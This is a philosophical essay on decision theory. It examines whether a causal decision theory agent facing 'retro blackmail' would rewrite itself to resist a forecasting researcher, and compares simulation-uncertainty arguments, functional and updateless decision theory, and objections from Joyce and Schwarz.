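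The "large class" therefore has to exclude two groups of problems. In the first, which includes the Alphabetical Box, the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its decision. The second consists of decision-determined problems in which the rewrite doesn't causally affect the prediction, such as retro blackmail, or Newcomb's problem when the predictor scanned the agent before it could change itself. Yudkowsky has since remarked that CDT evolves into the stranger Son-of-CDT rather than functional decision theory, a later relative of the timeless theory.

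### Can the agent repair itself completely?

The 2010 paper already explains why the repair is incomplete. Yudkowsky imagines Abby, who chooses sensibly unless she has exactly four options, in which case she picks the first alphabetically. If she compares her present algorithm with a corrected one, she has two options and sees that the corrected one is better. If someone offers her four algorithms, she picks the first alphabetically and may keep the fault.

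In Yudkowsky's view, a CDT agent has a similar blind spot about anything it does after the predictor has moved. It can see beforehand that it would be better off with a different algorithm, but afterwards it thinks a change would come too late to help. It can also see that it should have adopted an earlier way of reflecting that wouldn't treat such a change as too late, but it thinks it is now too late to adopt that as well. Higher levels of reflection don't help, because the agent uses causal counterfactuals at each level.

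In retro blackmail, the blind spot begins earlier, since the agent turns down the patch after its original code is written but before the researcher acts. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying systems approximating CDT wouldn't arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure. Others make the stronger claim that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

That claim depends on what counts as a fault. By the standard the agent applied at t, Son-of-CDT has nothing left to repair. It deters every threat its rewrite could have deterred, and gives in to the rest to avoid a larger loss. Someone who thinks the agent should also have considered what an accurate researcher would foresee will say that it has kept a harmful fault.

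Other decision theories can run into a similar limit. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, his comments to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares describes a theory whose agents take one box in Newcomb's problem but take both if they can see the million. Such an agent would do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that they will pay once they reach the city. The agent wouldn't pay once it got there, so it expects drivers to leave it behind. According to Soares, it would pay in advance to become something that rewards the driver, provided that the driver makes the prediction "after the moment of modification".

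Yudkowsky allows an exception for an agent that isn't "causal to the core". A human who two-boxes may also find other principles compelling, and a friend could appeal to those even after the predictor has left. If the friend persuades them to take one box, an accurate predictor will have foreseen this and put the million in it. The same would be true of a program that mostly followed CDT but could be argued into refusing every demand. Its openness to persuasion would already be in its original code, so a researcher who could also foresee the argument would not threaten it.

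## Would the agent resist if it thought it might be the threatener's simulation?

So far, the CDT agent has assumed, perhaps without justification, that it is the real agent and not the researcher's copy. If the researcher makes the forecast by running the original code in a simulation of events, the simulated program also reaches the moment when it can install the patch, and it has the same information as the real one. An agent at that moment might therefore be the simulation. If it is, its decision causes the forecast, so CDT has a reason to recommend the patch after all.

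### The argument from simulation

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this possibility as a solution to Newcomb's problem. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Someone in front of the boxes could decide on a whim, for example by counting the letters in some half-forgotten names from summer camp and taking one box if the total is odd. A predictor that is never wrong must predict such whims, so it must reproduce the memories behind them. Aaronson concludes that it must be running a copy of the chooser, who can't tell whether they are the original or the copy, even by pinching themselves, because the copy would do the same.

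The copy's choice decides whether the million goes into the box, so someone who might be the copy has a causal reason to take one box. The friend who can see inside the box is also no longer a reliable guide, because if the chooser is the copy, nobody has filled the real box yet.

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who credit the idea to Aaronson, Radford Neal (in 2006) and others, give the calculation in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. Suppose the agent has credence one half in being the simulation. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more if it is the simulation and $1,000 less if it is real:

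0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Taking one box is therefore worth $499,500 more than taking both. It would still be worth more if the agent thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was the simulation.

### The calculation for the patch

The patch needs a higher credence. Let s be the agent's credence, at the moment of rewriting, that it is the simulated agent. Suppose it expects the other instance to stay as it is, and suppose that an unpatched agent pays. In millions of dollars, the real agent loses:

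| | This agent is the simulation | This agent is real |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch | 0 | 150 |
| Stays as it is | 100 | 100 |

If the agent is the simulation, installing the patch leads the researcher to forecast a refusal, so the real agent never meets the virus and saves $100 million. If the agent is real, the simulation has already led the researcher to expect payment, and the patch costs the usual extra $50 million. The agent installs the patch when:

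100s > 50(1 − s), or s > 1/3

With one simulation and one real agent, s is naturally one half. The agent then expects to lose $75 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it installs the patch. A researcher who forecasts accurately predicts this and does not threaten the agent.

The threshold falls if the other instance might install the patch too. Let q be the probability that it does. A simulated agent now saves 100 + 50q by installing the patch, because a real agent that had patched itself would lose $150 million to a live virus. A real agent loses only 50(1 − q) by installing it, because the virus may not be coming. The condition becomes:

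s > (1 − q)/3

This makes the good outcome more robust. When the agent was sure of being real, the slightest doubt or cost could upset that outcome. If s is one half and the agent fully expects the other instance to install the patch, not installing it raises the expected loss by $75 million, so small doubts and costs no longer matter. The bad outcome disappears when s is above a third. When s is lower, both outcomes are still self-consistent. For example, if s is 0.25, the agent installs the patch only if it thinks the other instance has more than a 25 per cent chance of doing so.

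### When the demand arrives

A researcher who simulates the whole sequence also has to show the simulated agent a demand for money. An unpatched agent that receives a demand can wonder whether the virus is real. Refusing saves the real agent $100 million if this is the simulation and costs it $50 million if it isn't, so refusing is again the better choice if the agent thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is more than a third.

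Receiving the demand gives the agent some evidence about whether it is the simulation. An agent that expects to pay should think that both the real agent and the simulation will receive a demand, so its credence in being the simulation should be one half. An agent that expects to refuse should think that only the simulation will receive one, since an accurate researcher wouldn't blackmail the real agent. The agent refuses in either case, with or without the patch. Soares and Fallenstein remark that an agent using policy selection behaves as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was the blackmailer's prediction. The agent here uses ordinary CDT and is actually uncertain which of these is true.

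The researcher can avoid this by stopping the simulation just after the rewrite. They don't need to simulate the agent's response to the demand, because they already know that an unpatched CDT agent pays when it is sure the virus is real. An unpatched agent that received a demand would then know it wasn't in a simulation, and would pay. The agent would be uncertain only when deciding whether to install the patch, as in the calculation above.

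### Does the simulated agent care about the real one?

The simulated agent has no fortune to lose. Aaronson, replying to a commenter, says he is assuming that its goal is still to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. In *Can you control the past* (2021), Joe Carlsmith objects to this assumption. He imagines a simulated chooser who cares only about himself and knows that the predictor will shut him down as soon as he has chosen. This chooser doesn't care what goes into the real box, and the real chooser wants the extra thousand, so someone who might be either takes both boxes, however likely he thinks he is to be the simulation.

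The same objection applies to the patch. Suppose the simulated agent cares k times as much as the real agent does about each dollar the real agent loses. It then values the patch at 100 × k instead of 100. If s is one half, k must be at least one half for it to adopt the patch, and if k is zero, it won't adopt the patch whatever s is.

This may be less of a problem for software than for people. A trading program whose goal is to maximise the balance of a particular bank account keeps that goal in a simulation, because the goal refers to the account, not the program. A program whose goal is only a high figure in whatever account it is connected to has no such reason to protect anyone else's money.

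Carlsmith's stronger example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical software twins, each of which wants money only for itself. A CDT agent that doesn't know which twin it is still has no reason to cooperate, since defecting pays more for either twin. So even if uncertainty about being a simulation protects a CDT agent from retro blackmail, it doesn't solve every problem involving a copy.

### Does it see the same evidence?

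The agent must also be unable to tell which instance it is. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that a simulation that knew it was a simulation would no longer serve its purpose. Carlsmith describes a simulated chooser who sees a notice on the wall saying he is the simulation. He takes one box, so the predictor puts the million in it. The real chooser then sees a notice saying he is real and takes both boxes.

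In retro blackmail, a leak of this kind would help the agent. An agent that knew it was a simulation would install the patch, since doing so would cost it nothing and save the real agent $100 million. The researcher would then forecast a refusal and not deploy the virus. The real agent could leave the patch uninstalled and lose nothing, even though it would have paid if the virus had been deployed.

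A researcher who simulates the agent therefore has a strong incentive to make the simulation convincing. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that simulations resembling an AI's typical environment can leave the AI fundamentally uncertain whether it is in a simulation. But a more convincing simulation also gives the real agent more reason to take seriously the possibility that it is the simulated one.

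### Does anyone run it?

The third assumption is that the researcher actually runs the simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies players who can simulate an opponent whose source code they have, but must give up some payoff to do so. It notes that this makes it unclear whether they will run the simulation.

An agent that is unsure whether it is the simulation needs a rule for turning that uncertainty into a value of s. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The agent makes one choice if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, make her forget any earlier waking,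 and ask how likely she thinks heads is.

Halfers say that waking up gives Sleeping Beauty no information about the coin, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Thirders count the wakings she should expect under heads and under tails, and conclude that the probability of heads is 1/3. For Cooper and colleagues' agent, the halfer method gives a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and the thirder method gives 1/3.

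Suppose the researcher in retro blackmail runs a simulation with probability h and otherwise works out the forecast on paper. A halfer's credence s that it is the simulation is then h/2, and a thirder's is h/(1 + h). If the agent expects its other instance to stay unpatched, a halfer installs the patch when h is above two-thirds, and a thirder does so when h is above one half. If the researcher flips a fair coin to decide whether to simulate, the thirder is indifferent, while the halfer stays unpatched and pays.

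Conitzer gives some support to thirding in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). In additive games, where the payoffs from separate choices add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the payout expected in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles the matter. The result also doesn't apply directly to retro blackmail, which isn't additive because what the simulated agent saves by installing the patch depends on whether the real one installs it too.

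### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea extends when the predictor isn't running the agent. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. To make this precise, they use a *dependence function* to describe how the prediction responds to the agent's policy. For each probability that the agent takes an action, the function gives the probability of each prediction.

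Some dependence functions behave exactly as if the predictor ran the agent several times and applied a rule to the results. Only polynomials that can be written without negative coefficients do this. In these cases, Generalised Thirding sets the agent's credence in being at a given point according to how many instances of itself it should expect there. Models with enough simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes.

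Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT) needs no simulations at all. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with the policy that the agent expects to follow.
2. Work out how the prediction would shift if the agent became slightly more likely to take each action.
3. Choose a weight for the prediction, and a rule for how an action taken "as the prediction" would change it, so that together they reproduce that shift.
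4. Divide the agent's credence between being itself and being the prediction according to the weights, and apply CDT.

In retro blackmail, suppose the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent decides, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the forecast or the real agent. Suppose also that it expects to stay as it is. If it is the forecast, installing the patch raises its chance of being left alone from 10 to 90 per cent, which is worth $80 million. If it is the real agent, installing the patch costs 0.9 × $50 million, or $45 million. The two cases have equal weight and the gain is larger than the loss, so the agent installs the patch.

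The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Accuracy of the forecast | Better policy in advance | What CDT with GGT allows |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 57% | Stay as it is | Only staying |
| About 57% to 60% | Stay as it is | Either |
| 60% to about 67% | Install the patch | Either |
| Above about 67% | Install the patch | Only the patch |

A policy is "better in advance" if it has the lower expected loss when the forecast varies with it. This is an evidential standard, and CDT with GGT always allows the policy that is best by it, provided that the dependence function is differentiable (smooth enough to have a slope everywhere). Cooper and colleagues prove this by showing that CDT with GGT allows a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would improve the result expected in advance, which must be true of the best policy.

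Worse policies can pass it too. In the middle rows of the table, CDT with GGT also allows one random mixture of patching and staying, which does worse than either. Cooper and colleagues have a similar example, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one twin, Theodora, decides twice with no memory of the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her sister Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's decisions as the noisy majority verdict of three simulations of Dorothea, so she has credence 6/7 in being a simulation. CDT allows her to defect for certain, or to cooperate about 36 or about 88 per cent of the time. Judged in advance, cooperating 88 per cent of the time is the best policy she could choose, and cooperating 36 per cent of the time is the worst.

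### A researcher who must be sure

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the researcher deploys the virus only when confident of payment, which sounds like a threshold. A threshold makes the dependence function jump, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs of this kind can always save CDT when the function jumps.

Their counterexample involves a bottle of wine that a demon has poisoned if he predicted that the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100, so the best policy to choose in advance is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink should think that the wine is good. If the agent is real, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the demon's simulation, its choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't drink anyway. Under CDT, the agent should therefore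 drink.

The proof relies on two assumptions about the agent's beliefs. First, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and thinks that its action makes the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, the agent gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. An agent that kept worrying about poisoned wine while certain that it would never drink would violate the second assumption.

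This result does not apply to the simplest form of retro blackmail. Suppose the researcher can read from the code how likely the agent is to install the patch, and deploys the virus only if that probability is below 5 per cent. An agent that is certain to install the patch is far above that threshold. It expects no virus, loses nothing and has no reason to change its mind, so CDT allows the best policy.

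CDT also allows the worst outcome. An agent that expects to stay as it is could raise its probability of patching from 0 to 1 or 2 per cent without affecting the researcher's decision. GGT depends only on such small shifts, so the possibility that it is the forecast gives the agent no reason to install the patch, and it still has the usual reason not to if it is real. It therefore stays as it is and pays. The good outcome is again fragile, since a cost of one dollar would upset it.

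With that one-dollar cost, the wine problem returns. The best advance policy is now to install the patch 5 per cent of the time, which is just enough to deter the researcher. CDT allows an agent to randomise only if it is indifferent between the two actions. Cooper and colleagues don't let an agent's beliefs about where it is depend on the payoffs, so the same beliefs would have to make it indifferent at every cost. No beliefs can do this, because those that make it indifferent at a cost of one dollar would not do so at two.

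A researcher could also become sure by running the simulation ten times, with whatever randomness the agent uses, and deploying the virus only if no run installs the patch. The forecast then changes smoothly with the agent's policy. Counting instances gives the agent a credence of 10/11 that it is one of the simulations. If it is, and it expects the other instances' choices to stay the same, installing the patch would be enough to stop the virus. Running more simulations therefore gives the agent more reason to resist. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, Neal finds that several unreliable simulations can make it best to choose at random between one box and two.

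If the agent's code contains no randomness, it will either always install the patch or never install it. The researcher can learn which from one faithful run, so the threshold makes no difference and the agent only needs s to be above a third.

### Forecasts by proof or by statistics

The most damaging objection is that the researcher may not need a simulation, since they can recognise that the code implements CDT and do the agent's calculation themselves. Carlsmith makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might rely on genes or on watching many similar people.

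Aaronson argues that anything able to predict a person is by definition a copy of that person, because the person could have decided on any whim. This is a poor description of a CDT agent with $50 million at stake. If the patch looks more expensive, the agent will turn it down regardless of its memories, so the researcher can ignore almost everything else in its code. Carlsmith also notes that real incentives limit how arbitrarily someone will choose, whereas play money doesn't. One of Aaronson's commenters added that if the simulation argument became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether a person had accepted it. The person would then do better to take both boxes.

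Cooper and colleagues answer that an agent can identify with a forecast whether or not anyone simulated it. GGT shows what would follow from this, but it gives little reason to believe it. Many different weights reproduce the same dependence function and lead to the same policies, so an agent's credence in "being the forecast" isn't an estimate of any particular fact. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and they call the simulation approach causalist "or perhaps pseudo-causalist". The approach still differs from logical decision theory, in which one choice determines both the forecast and the rewrite, because an agent using GGT thinks it controls only one of them.

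An agent that believes only what its evidence supports will therefore respond differently depending on how the threatener makes the forecast. Neal recommends taking two boxes against a statistical predictor, but argues that CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box when the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts. CDT may first have to settle some instability in its answer. A researcher who has watched a thousand agents with the same original code turn down the patch has good evidence about what the next one will do, but that agent has no reason to think it is a simulation.

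The researcher can defeat this argument by not simulating the agent and making sure the agent knows that. An agent convinced that the researcher only writes proofs sets s at zero and turns down the patch. A short proof from its original code will show this, and the researcher gets $100 million. An agent convinced that the researcher runs simulations installs the patch. The simulation will show this, and the researcher gets nothing. An agent that doesn't trust the researcher's assurances will still resist only if it thinks a simulation is fairly likely. If it is a thirder that expects its other instance to stay unpatched, it has to think the chance is more than one half.

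## Is the causal agent mistaken to treat the forecast as fixed?

The researcher in retro blackmail forecasts what the agent will decide about the patch, yet a CDT agent treats that forecast as fixed when it makes the decision. Critics of CDT think this is an error and have proposed a different kind of counterfactual. Causalists reply that the agent is right to reject the patch and is only unlucky that someone has its original code.

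### Supposing a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the fullest statement of the critics' theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Other things in the world may compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who imagines a different sum should imagine it on both displays.

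They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of it, but mere correlation doesn't qualify. If two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A logical counterfactual is the imagined situation in which the function gives a different output and everything that depends on that output changes too. The formula differs from CDT's only in what the agent intervenes on:

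CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(act = a)]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(output of the decision function = a)]

In retro blackmail, the forecast depends on the function's output, because the researcher predicts what the original code will lead to. If the agent supposes that the output is "install the patch", it must also suppose that the researcher forecasts a refusal, and it loses nothing. If it supposes that the output is "stay as you are", the researcher forecasts payment and the agent loses $100 million. It therefore installs the patch, as the second of Soares and Fallenstein's two speakers did, and an accurate researcher does not blackmail it.

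Without a patch, the agent loses $100 million only if it would pay. An agent that kept using FDT would refuse anyway, so it wouldn't need a patch. Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate this with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, in a version of retro blackmail where the agent cannot rewrite itself. Their procedure lists the possible losses from best to worst (0, 100 and 150) and the two policies, Pay and Refuse. Starting with the best result, it searches for a proof that one of the policies leads there. It finds no proof that paying leads to a loss of 0, because the researcher's copy would pay too and the agent would receive the threat. It does find a proof for refusing, so it returns Refuse.

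An agent using EDT would also install the patch, but logical counterfactuals aren't the same as EDT's conditional probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein show the difference with a problem called Evidential Blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and sends a letter asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is one and the agent would refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Agents that pay lose $100.2 million on average, and agents that refuse lose $600,000. FDT recommends refusing, since the scandal doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function.

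### Why choosing a policy is not enough

UDT combines logical counterfactuals with policy selection. Policy selection alone is enough in Counterfactual Blackmail, where adopting a policy of refusing deters the researcher. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent choosing policies can always imitate one that updates on what it observes, while the reverse isn't true.

But the agent still needs a way to work out what each policy would lead to. Updateless CDT uses causal counterfactuals for this, so it still pays in retro blackmail. Considering more options doesn't help when the agent thinks a threat is equally likely whichever one it chooses.

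The two ingredients combine in four ways:

| In retro blackmail | Takes the live virus as given when the demand arrives | Chooses a whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal counterfactuals | Turns down the patch, then pays | Turns down the patch, then pays |
| Logical counterfactuals | Installs the patch, but would pay if it had no chance to | Refuses with or without the patch |

Logical counterfactuals therefore matter more than policy selection here. An agent that can install the patch before any demand arrives needs only the logical counterfactual. Policy selection matters if the agent can't rewrite itself and has to refuse when the virus is already live.

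### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The critics' main argument is that agents using logical counterfactuals do better. Against an accurate researcher, every agent that turns down the patch loses $100 million and every agent that installs it loses nothing. One-boxers have long made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1981) records their taunt to two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis was a two-boxer, reasoning that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one box. The agent in retro blackmail can similarly argue that it would have lost another $50 million if it had installed the patch.

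Schwarz replies that comparing how rich agents end up is relevant only if they all face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. A causalist can treat retro blackmail the same way. An agent whose original code leads to the patch faces a researcher who will do nothing, while an agent whose code doesn't faces a researcher who is about to release a virus. The two agents have different opportunities, and the patch saves neither of them anything.

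The critics can answer that the dinner host responds to what the guests have endorsed, while the researcher responds to what the agent will do. Retro blackmail is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that "depends on" is ambiguous. For a causalist, the result of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser can't affect, so the problem isn't fair. The forecast plays the same role in retro blackmail. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, finds a similar difficulty for the causalist, using a dialogue. Chloe, a two-boxer, complains that her opponent compares people who had different opportunities. When her opponent asks which comparison would be fair, Chloe falls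 back on familiar formulations of CDT. Each side relies on its own theory to decide which comparisons are fair, so comparing how much money people end up with can't settle the question by itself.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats decision theory like an experimental science, in which one varies one thing and measures the result. Greene argues that the two sides talk past each other because they disagree about what to vary. If the experiment varies acts and controls for everything they don't cause, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem earns an extra $1,000. If it varies people's decision theories, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's view someone can accept the causal approach and still favour one box.

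The two coin-toss trials described earlier, one patching finished agents and one altering their original code, are experiments of these two kinds. Retro blackmail is unusual because the patch changes how the agent decides but still counts as an act. Experimenters get the causalist's result if they vary the patch after the researcher has copied the code, but they have to vary the agent's original procedure to get the critic's result.

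### Joyce's reply and Schwarz's objections

Causalists can accept that some types of agent do better. Their standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that meeting such a predictor doesn't make an agent less rational. A two-boxer may wish they had been the type of person who takes one box, but that wish gives them no reason to take one box now.

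Greene quotes Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the money on Monday doesn't seem a sensible way to get a deposit made the Friday before.

Regret doesn't show that a choice was wrong either. Joyce (2012) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that an agent can rationally do something it knows it will later regret. Rationality requires only that it maximise causal expected utility, using beliefs that accurately reflect its evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. The agent in retro blackmail meets this standard, since it correctly believes that the patch won't affect the researcher.

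Schwarz also attacks FDT directly. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you *are* being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

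In Procreation, his other main example, logical counterfactuals extend to the agent's own existence. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, which leaves him with a worse life than a man who follows CDT.

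One of Schwarz's readers argued that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned the same way, since each would have had to accept misery for the sake of an earlier one. Schwarz answered that the father need only have *probably* decided as the son does. The example is awkward for anyone who relies on FDT in retro blackmail, because in both cases an earlier run of the same function has already had its effect, and the agent chooses as if it could still determine the result. The researcher is predicting the agent, whereas the father wasn't predicting his son, but subjunctive dependence as Yudkowsky and Soares define it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

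Schwarz suggests that an agent could imagine being the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which is a more modest supposition than that FDT gives a different output everywhere. This need not change what anyone's father did, and it could still favour the patch if being that kind of agent includes having had suitable original code. But the agent would need a reason to define its "kind" by its original code rather than by the program it is running now, and CDT doesn't supply one.

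Schwarz also thinks a better way to build agents that resist blackmail is to change what they care about. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse even if it follows CDT. In the virus case, an agent that valued not giving in at more than $50 million would refuse to pay if the damage were exactly $150 million. A researcher who found this pride in the original code would stay away. However, the programmers have to put it there, because a CDT agent without it would turn down a rewrite that added it, for the same reason it turns down the patch.

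### When the act is a choice of disposition

Some people think that the two sides are answering different questions, and that CDT is a theory of which act to choose while FDT is a theory of which commitments or dispositions to have. Elias Schmied proposes something like this in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. In a separate exchange with Schmied, a reader called Kenny suggests that the algorithm it is rational to choose may not output rational acts. He compares this to the conflict between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its results, and rule utilitarians, who judge it by the best general rule. Schmied replies that supporters of FDT make the stranger claim that the seemingly irrational act is itself correct, and he agrees with them.

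Causalists can't set the dispute aside by saying that FDT is right about dispositions and CDT about acts. That division works for Counterfactual Blackmail, where both theories recommend committing to refuse before the researcher reads the code and disagree only about what an uncommitted agent should do once the virus is live. In retro blackmail, however, they disagree about the commitment itself. The agent can choose either disposition, and CDT recommends the disposition to pay.

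Joyce's reply also applies here. Installing a disposition to refuse is an act with effects, and installing it today is different from having had it when the programmers wrote the original code. The agent can wish it had started out as a refuser and still see no benefit in becoming one. But the reply is less comforting here than in Newcomb's problem, where a causalist can add that a rational agent with enough warning would bind itself to take one box. In retro blackmail, the agent will turn down the patch however much warning it has, unless it is certain of being left alone or has some unrelated reason to accept.

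This also weakens one of the arguments for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to precommit to an action, it should be rational to act as though one had precommitted. CDT doesn't recommend precommitting in retro blackmail, so a causalist can accept that principle and still turn down the patch. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT advises agents to stop using it in future problems, which they think disqualifies it as a theory of rational choice. They report that Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept this inconsistency and hold that an agent can rationally want its later self to decide differently.

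Schwarz's $1 example supports the causalist's case about the patch less than Joyce's reply does. The example is persuasive because the threat has already been made, but when the agent decides about the patch, nobody has threatened it, and for all it knows nobody will. A causalist can say that the agent still has no influence over whether the threat comes, but that is the claim in dispute, and the intuition about paying the $1 doesn't support it.

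The agent is right about what its rewrite will cause. If it is mistaken, its mistake is to choose by those effects alone when it knows that an accurate forecast will match its decision. The critics' case is stronger for the patch than for the $1 blackmail, because with the patch the agent doesn't have to ignore anything it has seen. But their theory also has serious problems.

### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

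FDT asks the agent to suppose that its algorithm, which in fact outputs "stay", had output "patch" on the same input. That is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible, and they have no agreed method for working out what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its function's output. They describe finding such graphs from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

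The proof-searching procedure is an obvious method, but it can give badly wrong answers. Suppose someone uses it to find the best policy for a very simple program that always refuses. Arithmetic can prove that this program never outputs Pay. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so there is a proof that if the program pays, it loses nothing. The procedure may find this proof first and name Pay as the best policy. It avoids this error when it evaluates itself, because if it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would immediately choose that policy, which is a contradiction. Even then, the procedure works only where suitable proofs exist, so it can't handle a researcher who is right 90 per cent of the time.

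Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Schwarz is less optimistic, because mathematicians who suppose something false usually do so to derive a contradiction, and then stop. He also doubts that an agent's beliefs would still obey the laws of probability after such a supposition, because the agent would remain certain of axioms that rule it out.

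Defenders of FDT reply that a deterministic CDT agent also imagines an act it can't perform. Schwarz doesn't accept the comparison. He says that a causalist who imagines someone taking one box is imagining a person whose decision process leads to one box, which is possible.

### How far do similar algorithms move together?

The researcher may have only an old version of the agent's algorithm, a rough model of it, or notes about similar programs. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm when someone has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it, and how it should treat algorithms that are only similar. If an opponent copies the agent's move 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the right graph has two arrows pointing to the opponent's move, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. This graph is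 easy to draw when a problem states the percentages, but they know of no general way to get it from a description of the world.

In retro blackmail, the agent needs to know how likely the virus is under each supposition about its algorithm's output. Let p₁ be the probability of the virus supposing the output is "stay", and p₀ the probability supposing it is "patch". As with any commitment to refuse this demand, the patch is better when p₀ is less than two-thirds of p₁.

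CDT always sets p₀ equal to p₁. If the forecast comes from a perfect copy, FDT sets p₀ to 0 and p₁ to 1. If the copy is imperfect, critics have no agreed way of calculating the reduction from p₁ to p₀. Suppose the agent has learned a great deal since the researcher copied it, and it estimates the reduction at somewhere between a tenth and a half. It can't tell whether to install the patch, and FDT doesn't yet have a rule for narrowing the range.

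Observed accuracy doesn't establish that a forecast depends on the agent's algorithm. A researcher might forecast correctly by reproducing the agent's reasoning, or by noticing that programs from a certain company tend to pay. Only the forecast based on reasoning would clearly change with the algorithm's output.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes its algorithm outputs "patch" in this problem should suppose that the algorithm behaves differently in other problems too. If so, the agent might install the patch because of the benefits of a quite different decision in another problem.

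### Refusing when the threat is live

An agent that refuses in order to deter threats must sometimes refuse a real one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and has started a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays. If the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the demand, when it knows it will lose the $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, it pays.

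For the virus, the corresponding threshold is two-thirds, assuming that agents who would pay always receive the threat. An FDT agent would refuse to pay even if the researcher mistakenly released the virus against half of all refusers. It would lose an average of $75 million by refusing, compared with $100 million by paying, but each refuser hit by the virus would lose $150 million, which is $50 million more than if it had paid.

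One defender of FDT argued in an online discussion that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whom the blackmailer considered but never threatened. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

This drawback supports CDT less than it first appears to. Son-of-CDT also refuses a live threat if the researcher has read its current code. Causalists who approve of a CDT agent rewriting itself into son-of-CDT therefore can't object to installing the patch in retro blackmail merely because a patched agent might one day have to refuse a threat. They have to argue that this particular patch deters nobody.

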